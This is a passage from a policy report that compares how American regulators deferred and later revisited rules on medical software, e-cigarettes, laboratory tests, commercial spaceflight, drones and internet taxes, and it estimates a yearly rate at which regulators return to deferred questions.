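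Congress's foresight was also imperfect. The law omits life, disability and long-term care insurance, where insurers have the strongest motive to ask for genetic results. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 soon made much of the law's health insurance provisions redundant by stopping health insurers from charging people more because they were sick. In the first employment case to reach a jury verdict, in 2015, a Georgia warehouse company had taken cheek swabs from employees to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises. Two workers whom the tests cleared won about $2.2 million. Congress probably didn't anticipate such a case, but the law covered it because its ban was general.

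The table leaves out the 2008 law because Congress did not defer the question. It includes consumer tests for comparison, but they should be left out of any count of deferrals. The FDA was slow before 2010, but it never announced that it would wait, so the case does not meet the definition.

| Entry | Laboratory-developed tests | Consumer genetic tests (comparison only) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral and stated reason | 21 November 1997; the tests had improved care and sudden regulation could do harm (practice since 28 May 1976) | None stated; clock starts with the first sales of 23andMe's kit in November 2007 |
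| Default while waiting | Allowed, subject to laboratory inspections | Allowed in practice, though the FDA later said that the law required clearance |
| Trigger | Growing complexity and number of tests; repeated advice from expert committees | Plan to sell kits in drugstores |
| Years to reopening | 16.9, to the 2014 draft guidance (38.4 from 1976) | 2.6 |
| Years to return | 26.5 (47.9 from 1976) | 7.3 |
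| Status in December 2026 | Returned in 2024, but a court struck down the rule in 2025; no FDA rule in force | Returned; most health reports need authorisation or a one-time review |

The FDA returned to the issue of regulating laboratory-developed tests, but patients gained almost nothing from it, so an average that counts this case as a success would overstate the value of the option to wait.

### A software policy that stayed a draft

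The FDA took up medical software after the Therac-25, a radiation machine, injured patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987. Its designers had replaced the mechanical safety locks of earlier models with software. Faults in that software let the machine deliver up to a hundred times the intended dose, and several patients died. The machine had reached the market through the FDA's quickest route, which required a manufacturer to show only that a device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, although the older machines did not depend on software in the same way.

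In 1986 the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, promised the "least regulation consistent with the requirements of public health and safety" for software. The FDA drafted a policy in September 1987 and revised it in 1989, but never made it final and withdrew it in 2005. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) explains that software had by then become too varied and complex for the draft, and acknowledges that the agency has issued no overarching software policy since. The law firm Fish & Richardson's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* said the withdrawal left companies "somewhat in the dark" about which software counted as a device.

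In the meantime, riskier software still needed individual clearance, the FDA classified certain kinds of program by regulation, and its 1996 manufacturing rules required companies to check that the software in their devices worked. But there was no general answer to which software is a medical device or how the FDA should review a product that changes every few weeks.

The spread of smartphones led the FDA to say, at least partly, which medical software it would regulate. Its guidance, issued in draft in July 2011 and finalized in September 2013, divided health apps into those it would regulate, those outside its powers, and those it could regulate but would leave alone, such as apps that help people manage a disease. Before the guidance was final, Pfizer withdrew a calculator for rheumatology patients in 2011 because it gave wrong scores, and Sanofi recalled a diabetes app in 2012 because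 it could miscalculate an insulin dose. Members of Congress worried more about regulation than about such errors, and two senators tried to freeze the guidance.

The FDA did write a binding rule in 2011, which set light requirements for software that stores or transfers data from medical devices. In June 2014 it proposed to stop enforcing the rule but did not repeal it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in “Software Oversight Softened”*.

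Congress finally settled part of the question in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. These included some decision-support programs, which compare a patient's details with medical guidelines and recommend treatment. Shah (2017), in *The Oversimplification of Deregulation*, uses this change as a case study and finds it too blunt. A year later the FDA explained in draft guidance that a program generally falls outside its control if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice (Brennan 2017, *FDA Backs Off From Regulating Certain Types of Health Software*). That test works for a printed dosing formula that runs on a computer, but less well for a system trained on millions of records, whose reasons a doctor cannot check.

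### Threats, and how long they should last

In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) argues that an agency facing a new technology or business model can do better with informal methods (warning letters, guidance and public statements) than with rules. The facts are unclear and changing, so a rule would fix an early guess in place, while a threat is easy to issue and revise. Wu limits the argument to industries in rapid change, and accepts that informal methods are much harder to justify once an industry has settled.

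Brito (2014) objects that agencies already use informal statements to avoid White House review and other checks, and that threats with no legal force let them avoid even more of this oversight. Companies may obey anyway because they cannot risk angering their regulator, and then no court examines the agency's demands.

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) finds that the FDA's handling of software fits Wu's model closely and that the approach failed. A draft policy meant to last a few years became the permanent arrangement and grew outdated during a revolution in computing. Cortez argues that threats "calcify" into weak defaults over time, and that usually only a tragedy or another large failure revives an agency's interest.

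Cortez contrasts this with the FCC's treatment of internet access. In February 2004 its chairman, Michael Powell, who had hoped for a regulation-free internet, named four freedoms that broadband companies should respect, including the freedom to use any lawful application. In 2005 the FCC fined a North Carolina telephone company for blocking internet calls and adopted the freedoms as a policy statement. In 2008 it ordered the cable company Comcast to stop slowing file-sharing traffic. A court overturned the order in April 2010 because the FCC had not shown it had legal authority, and in December the agency wrote binding rules.

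Cortez concludes that agencies need not be so tentative with new technology. If they fear acting too early, they can write rules with time limits or try different methods of enforcement. If they prefer threats, they should use them briefly, as a step towards binding rules.

Later events support half of this advice. The FCC took six years and ten months to get from speech to binding rule, while the FDA took three decades, and the FCC enforced its principles in the meantime. But a court struck down most of the FCC's rules in January 2014. The agency replaced them in 2015, repealed the replacements in 2017 and brought them back in 2024, and in January 2025 an appeals court held that it lacked the power to impose them. By the spring of 2025 courts had ruled against both agencies on similar grounds. Moving from threats to rules is useful because it forces an agency to find out early whether it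 has authority, but only a clear statute can supply that authority.

Cortez also has stronger evidence of the FDA's inertia than of harm to patients. The Therac-25 accidents came before the draft policy, and the app recalls involved errors but no known wave of injuries. The case that the FDA should have done more rests on how poorly the old categories fit. Cortez's later *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes the agency's attempts to find better categories after 2017, including a pilot programme to certify trustworthy companies instead of reviewing each product. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to go further.

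Meanwhile, medical AI came to market under the old system. The FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. Kim (2026) points out that the legal definition of a device has hardly changed since 1976 and that the FDA has cleared the vast majority of these products as substantially equivalent to earlier ones, the route the Therac-25 took.

### E-cigarettes from 2011 to 2016

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. When e-cigarettes reached the United States around 2007, the FDA treated them as unapproved medicines and stopped shipments at the border. Importers sued, and in December 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes only as tobacco products unless sellers claimed the products treated a disease or addiction.

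Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, partly to undo the Supreme Court's ruling of 2000. The law covered cigarettes immediately, but the FDA had to adopt a rule to extend it to other tobacco products. The agency announced on 25 April 2011 that it would do so for e-cigarettes, proposed the rule on 25 April 2014 and published the final version on 10 May 2016. The five-year delay was due to slow drafting rather than a decision to wait, since the FDA had already decided to regulate. It still made a large difference. The share of American high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from about 1.5 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2015. Until 2016 no federal rule stopped shops from selling e-cigarettes to children, although most states had passed their own bans.

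The 2016 rule set a national minimum age and required manufacturers to show that each product was appropriate for the protection of public health. Companies with products already on sale had until August 2018 to apply, and could keep selling them for up to another year during the review. An earlier draft would have removed most flavoured products much sooner, but the White House budget office deleted that part.

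### The postponement and the court order

On 28 July 2017 the FDA's new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, moved the deadline for e-cigarette applications to August 2022. He argued that adult smokers would benefit from switching to a less harmful source of nicotine, since inhaling smoke is what makes cigarettes deadly, and that the agency needed time to write clear standards for applications. A British trial published in 2019 supported the argument about switching. After a year, 18 percent of smokers given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking, compared with 10 percent of those given patches, gum and similar products. The youth figures available in July 2017 also looked reassuring, as e-cigarette use among high-school students had fallen to 11.3 percent in 2016.

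The trend then reversed faster than regulators could have changed the rules. Use among high-school students rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 20.8 percent in 2018, according to the government's annual survey, and the number of users across middle and high schools rose from 2.1 million to 3.6 million. Much of the growth came from Juul, a small, high-nicotine device that had gone on sale in 2015. In September 2018 Gottlieb called youth vaping an epidemic. In March 2019 the FDA proposed bringing the deadline for most flavoured products forward by one year, to 2021.

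Paediatricians and health charities had already sued in March 2018, before the worst figures appeared. On 15 May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm, of the federal court in Maryland, ruled that the FDA had in effect rewritten the law by suspending a requirement set by Congress, and had done so without the public comment that a rule needs. Courts seldom review a decision not to enforce a law, but the plaintiffs could challenge this one because the FDA had announced it as a general policy for a whole industry, with a date attached.

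On 12 July 2019 the judge gave companies ten months to apply for authorisation, and later allowed four more because of the pandemic. By 9 September 2020 they had submitted applications for more than six million products. The FDA rejected the great majority and by 2025 had authorised a few dozen, including Juul's. The share of high-school students using e-cigarettes peaked at 27.5 percent in 2019 and fell to 7.8 percent in 2024. A national minimum age of 21, limits on flavoured cartridges, school closures and Juul's cutbacks came in the same period, so the court order's effect cannot be separated from theirs. Unauthorised disposable products, many of them from China, are still widely sold in shops.

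The dates do not fit well with critics' frequent claim that the postponement caused the surge. The 2018 survey took place in the spring, before the original August deadline, and Juul could have stayed on sale until August 2019 under the original rule. The postponement may have made companies bolder, and it probably worsened the 2019 figures. The earlier wait did more harm, since a rule on flavours and marketing would have met less resistance while the product's market was still small.

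| Entry | Medical software | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral and stated reason | September 1987; least regulation consistent with safety | 28 July 2017; to write clear standards and keep less harmful products available to smokers |
| Default while waiting | Mixed: riskier products needed clearance, and the FDA left much of the rest alone | Allowed for products on sale by 8 August 2016; newer ones needed authorisation |
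| Trigger | Smartphone apps and industry demand for clarity | Rise in youth vaping for the reopening; paediatricians' lawsuit for the return |
| Years to reopening | 27.8, to the House vote on the Cures Act (20.4 to a proposed rule on data-transfer software) | 1.6 |
| Years to return | 29.2 (23.4 to the rule on data-transfer software) | 2.0, by court order (3.1 to the deadline that the court finally set) |
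| Status in December 2026 | Returned narrowly, mostly to loosen control; no general software policy | Returned; products need authorisation, with widespread illegal sales |

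## Drones, human spaceflight and internet taxes: deferrals with dates in law

Most of the deferrals in finance, health and internet law had no end date, so people can argue about whether the regulator revisited the issue late. In three other American cases Congress wrote a date into the statute, which anyone can compare with what happened. It barred states from putting new taxes on internet access until 2001, barred the FAA from writing most passenger-safety rules for private spacecraft until 2012, and ordered the FAA to open ordinary airspace to drones by 30 September 2015. None of the three ended in a famous disaster, so the bias towards scandals affects them less. They are the fairest test of whether a wait ends on time, though probably one that favours wait-and-see, since a legislature that names a date at least intends to look at the question again.

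### Eight years that became twenty-three

In October 2004 SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane, won a $10 million prize for private flight to space. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act became law on 23 December. It gave the FAA power over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft but suspended most of that power for eight years. This "learning period" was meant to let a young industry develop with fewer regulatory burdens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

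The FAA still licenses every launch to protect people on the ground. It requires life support, fire suppression, crew training and a successful test flight before passengers go up, as FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains. Operators must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent in writing. Congress also made an exception that lets the FAA restrict a design feature or practice that has already caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss.

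The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* records eight extensions:

| Date of the extension | New end date | Law that contained it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2012 | 1 October 2015 | FAA reauthorisation |
| 30 September 2015 | 1 April 2016 | Short-term FAA extension |
| 25 November 2015 | 1 October 2023 | Commercial space act |
| 30 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | Stopgap spending law |
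| 26 December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | Short-term FAA extension |
| 8 March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | Short-term FAA extension |
| 16 May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | FAA reauthorisation |
| 23 December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Annual defence act |

Only one of these laws was mainly about space. The others were bills that Congress had to pass for other reasons, so few members had to defend the ban on its own. The ban lapsed for five days before Congress extended it on 16 May 2024. The FAA was free to propose rules during that time but had none ready.

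### What the flights could teach

After SpaceShipOne's third and last trip to space in 2004, no private American vehicle carried anyone there until December 2018. The extensions of 2012 and 2015 had a sound reason, since a rule would have rested on three flights by a retired prototype.

Flights then became more frequent. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts 15 licensed or permitted flights with people aboard from 2004 to 2020 and 27 from January 2021 to June 2024. The total had reached 51 by May 2025. *Aerospace America*, an engineering society's magazine, reported that the three companies in the business had carried 78 passengers by late August 2024, not counting their own staff and founders.

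No passenger or government astronaut has died on these flights. The only fatal accident happened during a test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo in October 2014, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The exception in the law allowed the FAA to respond with a rule, but it did not issue one, and the accident investigators had not recommended one.

That crash is the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital launches, a rate of 2.8 percent. With so few flights, the true risk could be from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7. NASA, the US space agency, asks companies that carry its astronauts to show that the chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. Showing that from the flight record alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 800 flights in a row without a loss. Companies carried out twelve commercial operations with people aboard in 2023, and at that pace 800 would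 take 67 years.

*Report to Congress* (2023), by the FAA's industry advisory committee, COMSTAC, argued that informed consent should remain central until flights are routine and frequent, "which could take decades". If readiness is judged by the number of flights, the learning period has no practical end. But NASA judges a design from engineering analysis without waiting for a flight record, and nothing about spaceflight prevents the FAA from learning the same way.

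### The standards that were supposed to come first

In 2015 Congress attached tasks to the delay in regulating human spaceflight, which made the delay look like planned adaptation. The FAA was to help companies write voluntary safety standards, report regularly on their progress, set out how to judge when the industry was ready for rules, and commission an independent review. The report on readiness was due in August 2016 and arrived in October 2017, and a transition plan due in March 2022 arrived in September 2023.

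The standards came later still. In 2016 ASTM International, a standards organisation, formed a committee to write them, but by September 2023 it had published only one specific to the safety of people on board, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors. Three more followed in October and November 2023, just before the ban was due to run out. The timing fits the argument that companies write standards when they expect rules, though it may be a coincidence. The FAA does not know how many companies use the published standards, and its advisers judged their use to be minimal.

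The ban also made it harder for the FAA to do the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend. Officials told GAO that they could not hire people for duties the agency had no legal authority to perform, and that uncertainty about the end date made the work hard to justify. Between 2010 and 2021 the FAA's research centre for commercial space spent about $2.1 million on the safety of people aboard, or roughly $175,000 a year.

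### Industry, the FAA and RAND

All the companies that fly people want to keep the ban. They argue that three operators with three very different vehicles give a regulator too little to generalise from. William Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX executive, told a Senate committee in 2023 that premature rules could freeze the industry at an early stage and slow the arrival of safer technology. The Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade body, told Aerospace America that rules written now would fit the vehicles now flying and could shut out newer designs. Wisconsin's 80-pound limit on delivery robots suggests that this fear is reasonable.

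The FAA told Congress in September 2023 that it and the industry were both ready for a new safety system, and suggested that the absence of rules might explain why there were so few standards. The RAND Corporation, which carried out the independent review, found that the ban had not in itself helped to produce standards, and recommended that Congress let it expire and give the FAA more money. But RAND also criticised the FAA's indicators of readiness as too vague for a scientifically valid assessment, as did COMSTAC.

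Wayne Monteith, who ran the FAA's space office from 2019 to 2022, thinks regulators should write rules before a catastrophe, because the death of a celebrity passenger would lead to rushed ones. George Nield, his predecessor, would rather stop arguing about the date and let each company choose among several accepted ways of showing that its vehicle is safe.

The industry had the better argument until regular flights began. Since then RAND's has been stronger, because nearly two decades of waiting had produced one directly relevant standard and no agreed way to tell when to stop waiting. The industry's view still has official support. In April 2025 a committee that the FAA had set up to advise on possible rules found no "urgent need for a new safety framework". The FAA closed COMSTAC the same year and now has no formal body for consulting the industry.

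If the ban ends, the FAA will be allowed, but not required, to propose a rule. In 2023 the FAA estimated that a final rule would take about five years from the start of its advisory committee that April, or until about 2028, if Congress did not extend the ban again. Congress did extend it. The committee has now finished its work, so if the ban does end on 1 January 2028, a rule might follow in about 2031. Monteith's rough figure of five years for any new rulemaking would put the rule in 2033, twenty-eight years after the first ban.

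### A three-year tax ban that became permanent

The spending package of 21 October 1998, which stopped the CFTC's work on swaps, also contained the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The act barred state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. Around ten states that already taxed access could keep doing so. The act did not exempt online shopping from sales tax. A 1992 Supreme Court ruling, which the Court overturned in 2018, kept states from collecting that tax from distant sellers.

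The sponsors, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who had also written Section 230, feared that thousands of local authorities would each try to tax the new medium, and they wanted time for a study. Congress set up a commission of nineteen members from government and business and let it make only recommendations that two-thirds of them supported. The commission reported in April 2000 without that majority on the main tax questions, so the three-year deferral produced a record of the disagreement.

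Congress then renewed the ban repeatedly, and twice it did so late:

- The ban ran out on 21 October 2001. Five weeks later Congress renewed it to 1 November 2003.
- It lapsed again for thirteen months. A law of 3 December 2004 restored it, backdated, until 1 November 2007.
- On 31 October 2007, with a day to spare, Congress added seven years.
- From 2014 a series of spending laws extended it for weeks or months at a time, finally to 1 October 2016.
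- On 24 February 2016 President Obama signed a customs law with a clause that made the ban permanent.

As of mid-2020, the customs law also ended the exception for states with older taxes. Those states lost several hundred million dollars a year in revenue, much of it in Texas.

The end dates did give opponents some influence. The House voted for a permanent ban in September 2003, but senators who spoke for the states, including Republican former governors, held out for a temporary one. They could then bargain over the ban's scope at each renewal, and they protected the older taxes for another twelve years. Without an end date, opponents would have had to repeal the ban, and they never had the votes.

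Donald Bruce, John Deskins and William Fox found in 2004 that people in the states with older taxes were no less likely to be online than people elsewhere. But in 2006 the economist Austan Goolsbee estimated that a tax on broadband, which was then spreading from city to city, could keep suppliers out of some markets altogether and so cost consumers several times what it raised there. That is a good argument for a temporary ban while networks are being built, but a weak one for a permanent ban. About a quarter of American households were online in 1998, and by 2016 nearly three-quarters of adults had broadband at home.

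### Drones: when waiting means no

The FAA, by contrast, restricted drones while it decided how to regulate them. On 13 February 2007 it published a notice that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft in American airspace without specific authority. Companies could apply for experimental certificates, but these did not permit paid work. Hobbyists could keep flying under voluntary guidance issued in 1981. The FAA was concerned that a drone has no pilot on board to see and avoid other aircraft. It said it was studying whether to create a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight.

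Five years later it had not proposed one. The law of 14 February 2012 that first extended the spaceflight ban also ordered the FAA to integrate civil drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015, and allowed it to approve some flights sooner. Congress was giving both industries what they had asked for, which was delayed regulation of spacecraft and faster action on drones.

The prohibition's legal basis was shaky. The FAA tried to fine Raphael Pirker $10,000 after he filmed the University of Virginia from a foam glider for a promotional video. In March 2014 a judge dismissed the case, partly because the 2007 notice was not a binding rule. The full safety board reversed that decision in November, and Pirker settled for $1,100.

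In September 2014 the FAA began granting exemptions one company at a time, starting with filmmakers. It granted more than 5,000 in two years and required each operator to hold a pilot's certificate for crewed aircraft. The FAA proposed a general rule in February 2015 and adopted it in June 2016, almost nine months after the deadline. Anyone who passes a written test may now fly a drone of up to 55 pounds for pay, normally below 400 feet and within sight.

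### What the delay cost

The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, the drone makers' trade body, estimated in 2013 that drones would add $82 billion to the American economy between 2015 and 2025 and that every year of delay would cost more than $10 billion. Lobbyists quoted this estimate more than any other. The association assumed that farmers would buy most of the drones, but photography and surveying became the main early uses. It also counted all spending on drones as a gain, including money that people would otherwise have spent on something else.

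Evidence from individual companies is narrower but more solid. Paul Misener of Amazon told a Senate panel in March 2015 that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that the model was already obsolete. He added that no other country had made Amazon wait more than a month or two. Amazon tested its drones abroad and made its first customer delivery in England in December 2016. Small operators had to get a pilot's certificate and spend months on paperwork, or risk a fine.

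Nobody has measured how much the prohibition improved public safety. The gain was probably small, because the prohibition applied to the operators with the most to lose from an accident, while hobbyists flew the same machines.

### The bar on rules for hobbyists

The 2012 law also forbade the FAA to make any rule about model aircraft flown for recreation under a club's safety guidelines. A photographer could therefore fly a small drone over a field for fun, but needed federal permission to sell the pictures. Pilots reported 238 drone sightings in 2014 and more than 650 in roughly the first seven months of 2015.

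In December 2015 the FAA required hobbyists to register their drones. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement in May 2017 because the 2012 law plainly forbade it, and Congress restored it that December. By January 2018 owners had registered more than a million drones, nearly nine in ten of them for hobby use. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an army helicopter near New York while the operator could see neither aircraft. The helicopter landed safely.

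The bar had no end date and lasted 6.6 years, until Congress repealed it on 5 October 2018 and set conditions for recreational flying, including a knowledge test. Security agencies pressed for the repeal because they wanted a way to identify drones in flight, and a system that exempted hobbyists would have missed most drones. In January 2021 the FAA published its remote identification rule, which requires drones to broadcast their identity and position. Operators had until September 2023 to comply, and the FAA then used enforcement discretion for another six months because equipment was scarce.

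### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Deliveries and pipeline inspections need drones that fly farther than the operator can see. The 2016 rule allowed such flights only by individual waiver, and the FAA put off writing a general rule. In May 2024 Congress gave the agency four months to propose one and sixteen months after that to issue the final version. The proposal came on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late, which made the final rule due on 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the text since 10 July. It was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

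The hardest question is which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances, which reverses the usual order. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026, and federal auditors later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions. *The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) describes private pilots' fears. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026), an analysis for a Washington think tank, stresses what the rule could do for emergency response, inspection and logistics if the FAA gets the safety design right.

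The FAA has at least looked for evidence while waiting. Its BEYOND test programme, which ended in 2025, found further problems. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, August 2026) describes a second phase that will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. Drone companies already expect to need more than the pending rule, which industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call a starting point for flying at commercial scale.

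### What a date in the law achieved

Every date brought the question back to the people who had postponed it. The Commission's duty to review the E-Commerce Directive was less effective at this, and Section 230, which had no date, was far less so. The usual result was more waiting. Congress extended the spaceflight ban at all eight of its end dates. It renewed the internet tax ban until it made it permanent, much as it had followed the short ban on swaps rules with a lasting exclusion. The FAA has produced two of the drone documents that Congress required, one nine months late and the other eleven.

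The drone deadlines worked better than the end dates for the bans on spaceflight rules and internet taxes, even though a ban with an end date lapses if Congress does nothing, whereas a missed deadline changes nothing. This is probably because the law forbade commercial drone flight in the meantime and the industry itself pressed for a rule. Spaceflight companies gain from the delay, and a rule would protect a few dozen wealthy passengers a year, each of whom has signed a consent form. Internet providers and their customers gained from the tax ban, and the states that lost from it could delay a permanent ban but not prevent it.

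If the ban on spaceflight safety rules expired, passengers would still have only their current protection for at least several years, so supporters of regulation have little to gain from winning a single vote. An end date would matter more if a basic rule took effect automatically unless Congress stopped it, which is relevant to proposals for sunset clauses in AI laws. Very short extensions seem to be the worst arrangement. Between September 2023 and May 2024, the FAA faced four different end dates, each too close to plan around.

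In the case records, renewing a ban does not count as a reopening, because it postpones the question again. Internet taxes are also recorded as having no return, because the 2016 law, though binding, settled the matter by permanently banning the taxes that Congress had put off.

| Entry | Human spaceflight, United States | Internet access taxes, United States | Drones, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
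| Deferral and stated reason | 23 December 2004; to let a young industry develop with fewer burdens | 21 October 1998; to hold off a patchwork of local taxes during a study | 13 February 2007; drones could not see and avoid other aircraft, and a review was under way |
| Default while waiting | Allowed, with a launch licence and passengers' written consent | Allowed and untaxed, except in states with older taxes | Commercial flight forbidden without individual approval; hobby flight allowed |
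| Trigger | None yet | None | Industry demand, which led to the 2012 law |
| Years to reopening | Open: at least 21.9 (18.3 to the committee on possible rules) | None (1.5 to the study commission's report) | 8.0 |
| Years to return | Open: at least 21.9 | None; at least 28.1 (17.3 to the permanent ban) | 9.4 (flights beyond the operator's sight: open, at least 10.4 from 2016) |
| Status in December 2026 | Open; the ban runs to 1 January 2028 | Closed without a return; the ban is permanent | Returned; the rule on flights beyond sight was under final review on 3 December |

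## How often regulators came back, and how fast

Drones, human spaceflight and internet taxes bring the number of cases to twelve. All twelve were hand-picked, since a random sample would require a full list of deferrals, and none exists. Most are American, most are well known, and four involve the FDA. Counts from this sample are a rough guide to prominent deferrals but a poor guide to forgotten ones.

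| Case | Start of the wait | Default while waiting | Years to reopening | Years to return | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet liability, US | Feb 1996 | Allowed | 22.1 | 22.2 | Trafficking ads on Backpage | Returned narrowly |
| Hosting liability, EU | June 2000 | Allowed | 20.5 | 22.4 | Diverging national laws | Returned |
| Internet telephony (911 calls), US | Feb 2004 | Allowed | 0 | 1.3 | Company petitions and state rules, then failed 911 calls | Returned |
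| Internet access taxes, US | Oct 1998 | Untaxed in most states | None | None; at least 28.1 | None | Closed by a permanent ban |
| Swaps, US | Oct 1998 | Allowed | 11.1 | 11.7 | 2008 financial crisis | Returned |
| Crypto-assets, US | Dec 2023 | Disputed | 0.4 | Open; at least 2.9 | Industry demand | Open |
| Laboratory-developed tests, US | Nov 1997 | Allowed | 16.9 | 26.5 | Growth of testing, expert advice | Returned, then struck down |
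| Consumer genetic tests, US (comparison only) | Nov 2007 | Allowed in practice | 2.6 | 7.3 | Plan to sell kits in drugstores | Returned |
| Medical software, US | Sept 1987 | Mixed | 27.8 | 29.2 | Smartphone apps, industry demand | Returned narrowly, mostly to loosen |
| E-cigarettes, US | July 2017 | Allowed if already on sale | 1.6 | 2.0 | Youth vaping, then a lawsuit | Returned |
| Human spaceflight, US | Dec 2004 | Allowed with consent | None | Open; at least 21.9 | None | Open |
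| Commercial drones, US | Feb 2007 | Forbidden | 8.0 | 9.4 | Industry demand | Returned |

Only eleven of the twelve cases are deferrals, because the FDA never announced that it would wait on consumer genetic tests. Regulators reopened nine of the eleven and acted on eight. Seven of those eight actions are still in force, all except the rule on laboratory tests.

Crypto-assets are the closest to a return among the three cases without one, despite the September vote that PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) called a major setback for the industry. A pending SEC proposal would exempt offerings of up to $5 million over four years, and others of up to $75 million, from ordinary registration, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). If the SEC adopts it, that will count as a return.

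### The median wait

The median wait was 17 years for the eight finished cases and is about 22 years when the three unfinished ones are included. Four of the eleven waits ended in less than twelve years, and five others have lasted more than 22. The median would stay between 21.9 and 22.4 years however the unfinished cases end, even if the SEC adopted its crypto rule tomorrow and the FAA never regulated spaceflight.

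The median wait before a regulator or legislature formally reopened a question was 17 years across the eleven cases, but the median time from reopening to a binding rule was about 16 months. The definition of reopening exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out years of hearings and failed bills. Even so, the waits were long mainly because regulators and legislatures did not take up the question. Laboratory tests are the exception, with almost ten years between the draft guidance and the rule.

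Companies that wanted a change prompted four of the nine reopenings, on internet telephony, crypto-assets, medical software and drones. Visible harm prompted three, on Section 230, swaps and e-cigarettes. Conflicting national laws prompted the European one, and expert advice about a growing industry prompted the one on laboratory tests. None began with a scheduled review. Reopenings prompted by companies usually gave them more freedom, as with drones and medical software, so a high rate of reopening does not necessarily mean more protection.

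### The yearly return rate

The yearly return rate is returns divided by years waited, open cases included. The eight finished cases waited 124.7 years between them, and the three unfinished ones have waited 52.9 so far, which makes 177.6:

rate = 8 ÷ 177.6 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent a year

If regulators are equally likely to return in any year, the chance that they return at least once within t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.045 a year, that chance is 13 percent within three years (1 − e^(−0.135)) and 36 percent within ten (1 − e^(−0.45)).

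Some of the scoring decisions are open to dispute, so it matters how far the result moves when one of them changes:

| Change | Returns | Years waited | Yearly rate | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 177.6 | 4.5% | 13% | 36% |
| Leave out the unfinished cases (a mistake) | 8 | 124.7 | 6.4% | 18% | 47% |
| Add consumer genetic tests | 9 | 184.9 | 4.9% | 14% | 39% |
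| Drop internet taxes | 8 | 149.5 | 5.4% | 15% | 41% |
| Drop internet telephony | 7 | 176.3 | 4.0% | 11% | 33% |
| Count the 2025 stablecoin law as the crypto return | 9 | 176.3 | 5.1% | 14% | 40% |
| Start the clock on laboratory tests in 1976 | 8 | 199.0 | 4.0% | 11% | 33% |
| Treat laboratory tests as never returned | 7 | 180.1 | 3.9% | 11% | 32% |
| Count only rules that tightened control and still stand | 5 | 180.7 | 2.8% | 8% | 24% |

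Dropping any single case leaves the yearly rate between 4.0 and 5.4 percent. The last row makes the biggest difference. It leaves out drones, where the rule lifted a prohibition, and treats medical software and laboratory tests as still waiting. That row is the most relevant to whether a regulator that allows a technology will later control it, and the ten-year chance in that row is about one in four.

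Random variation affects the estimate more than any of these choices. With only eight returns, the true yearly rate could plausibly be between 1.9 and 8.9 percent, which puts the chance of a return within ten years at 18 to 59 percent. Both ranges are too narrow because they assume a random sample of unrelated cases, but one October 1998 spending law started two of the waits.

The assumption of a constant chance of return also fits only roughly, because returns tended to come very early or very late. Excluding crypto-assets, which are too recent to count, regulators returned within three years in two of the other ten cases (20 percent) and within ten years in three (30 percent). The formula gives 13 and 36 percent.

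The yearly chance that regulators would return did not fall as these industries grew, although Callander's argument about entrenchment implies that it should. Regulators returned three times in the combined 86 years that the cases spent in their first decade of waiting (3.5 percent a year) and five times in the 92 years after that (5.4 percent a year), a difference too small to mean much. The late returns were weaker, though. The three early ones, on emergency calls, e-cigarettes and drones, all stand. Of the five late ones, only the Digital Services Act and the swaps rules were broad and lasting. Congress wrote a narrow exception to Section 230 and mostly loosened control over medical software, and a court threw out the rule on laboratory tests. If entrenchment had an effect here, it limited what regulators could achieve when they returned.

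### How long a rule takes once work starts

Several studies have timed ordinary rulemaking, which begins after an agency has decided to act. Their results show how much of a long wait could be due to slow drafting.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covered all 58 significant standards that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months from OSHA's first public announcement of the work, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. On average, the last 39 months came after OSHA had published a proposal. Officials and experts blamed the long timelines on added procedural steps, shifting priorities and the large amount of evidence that courts required.

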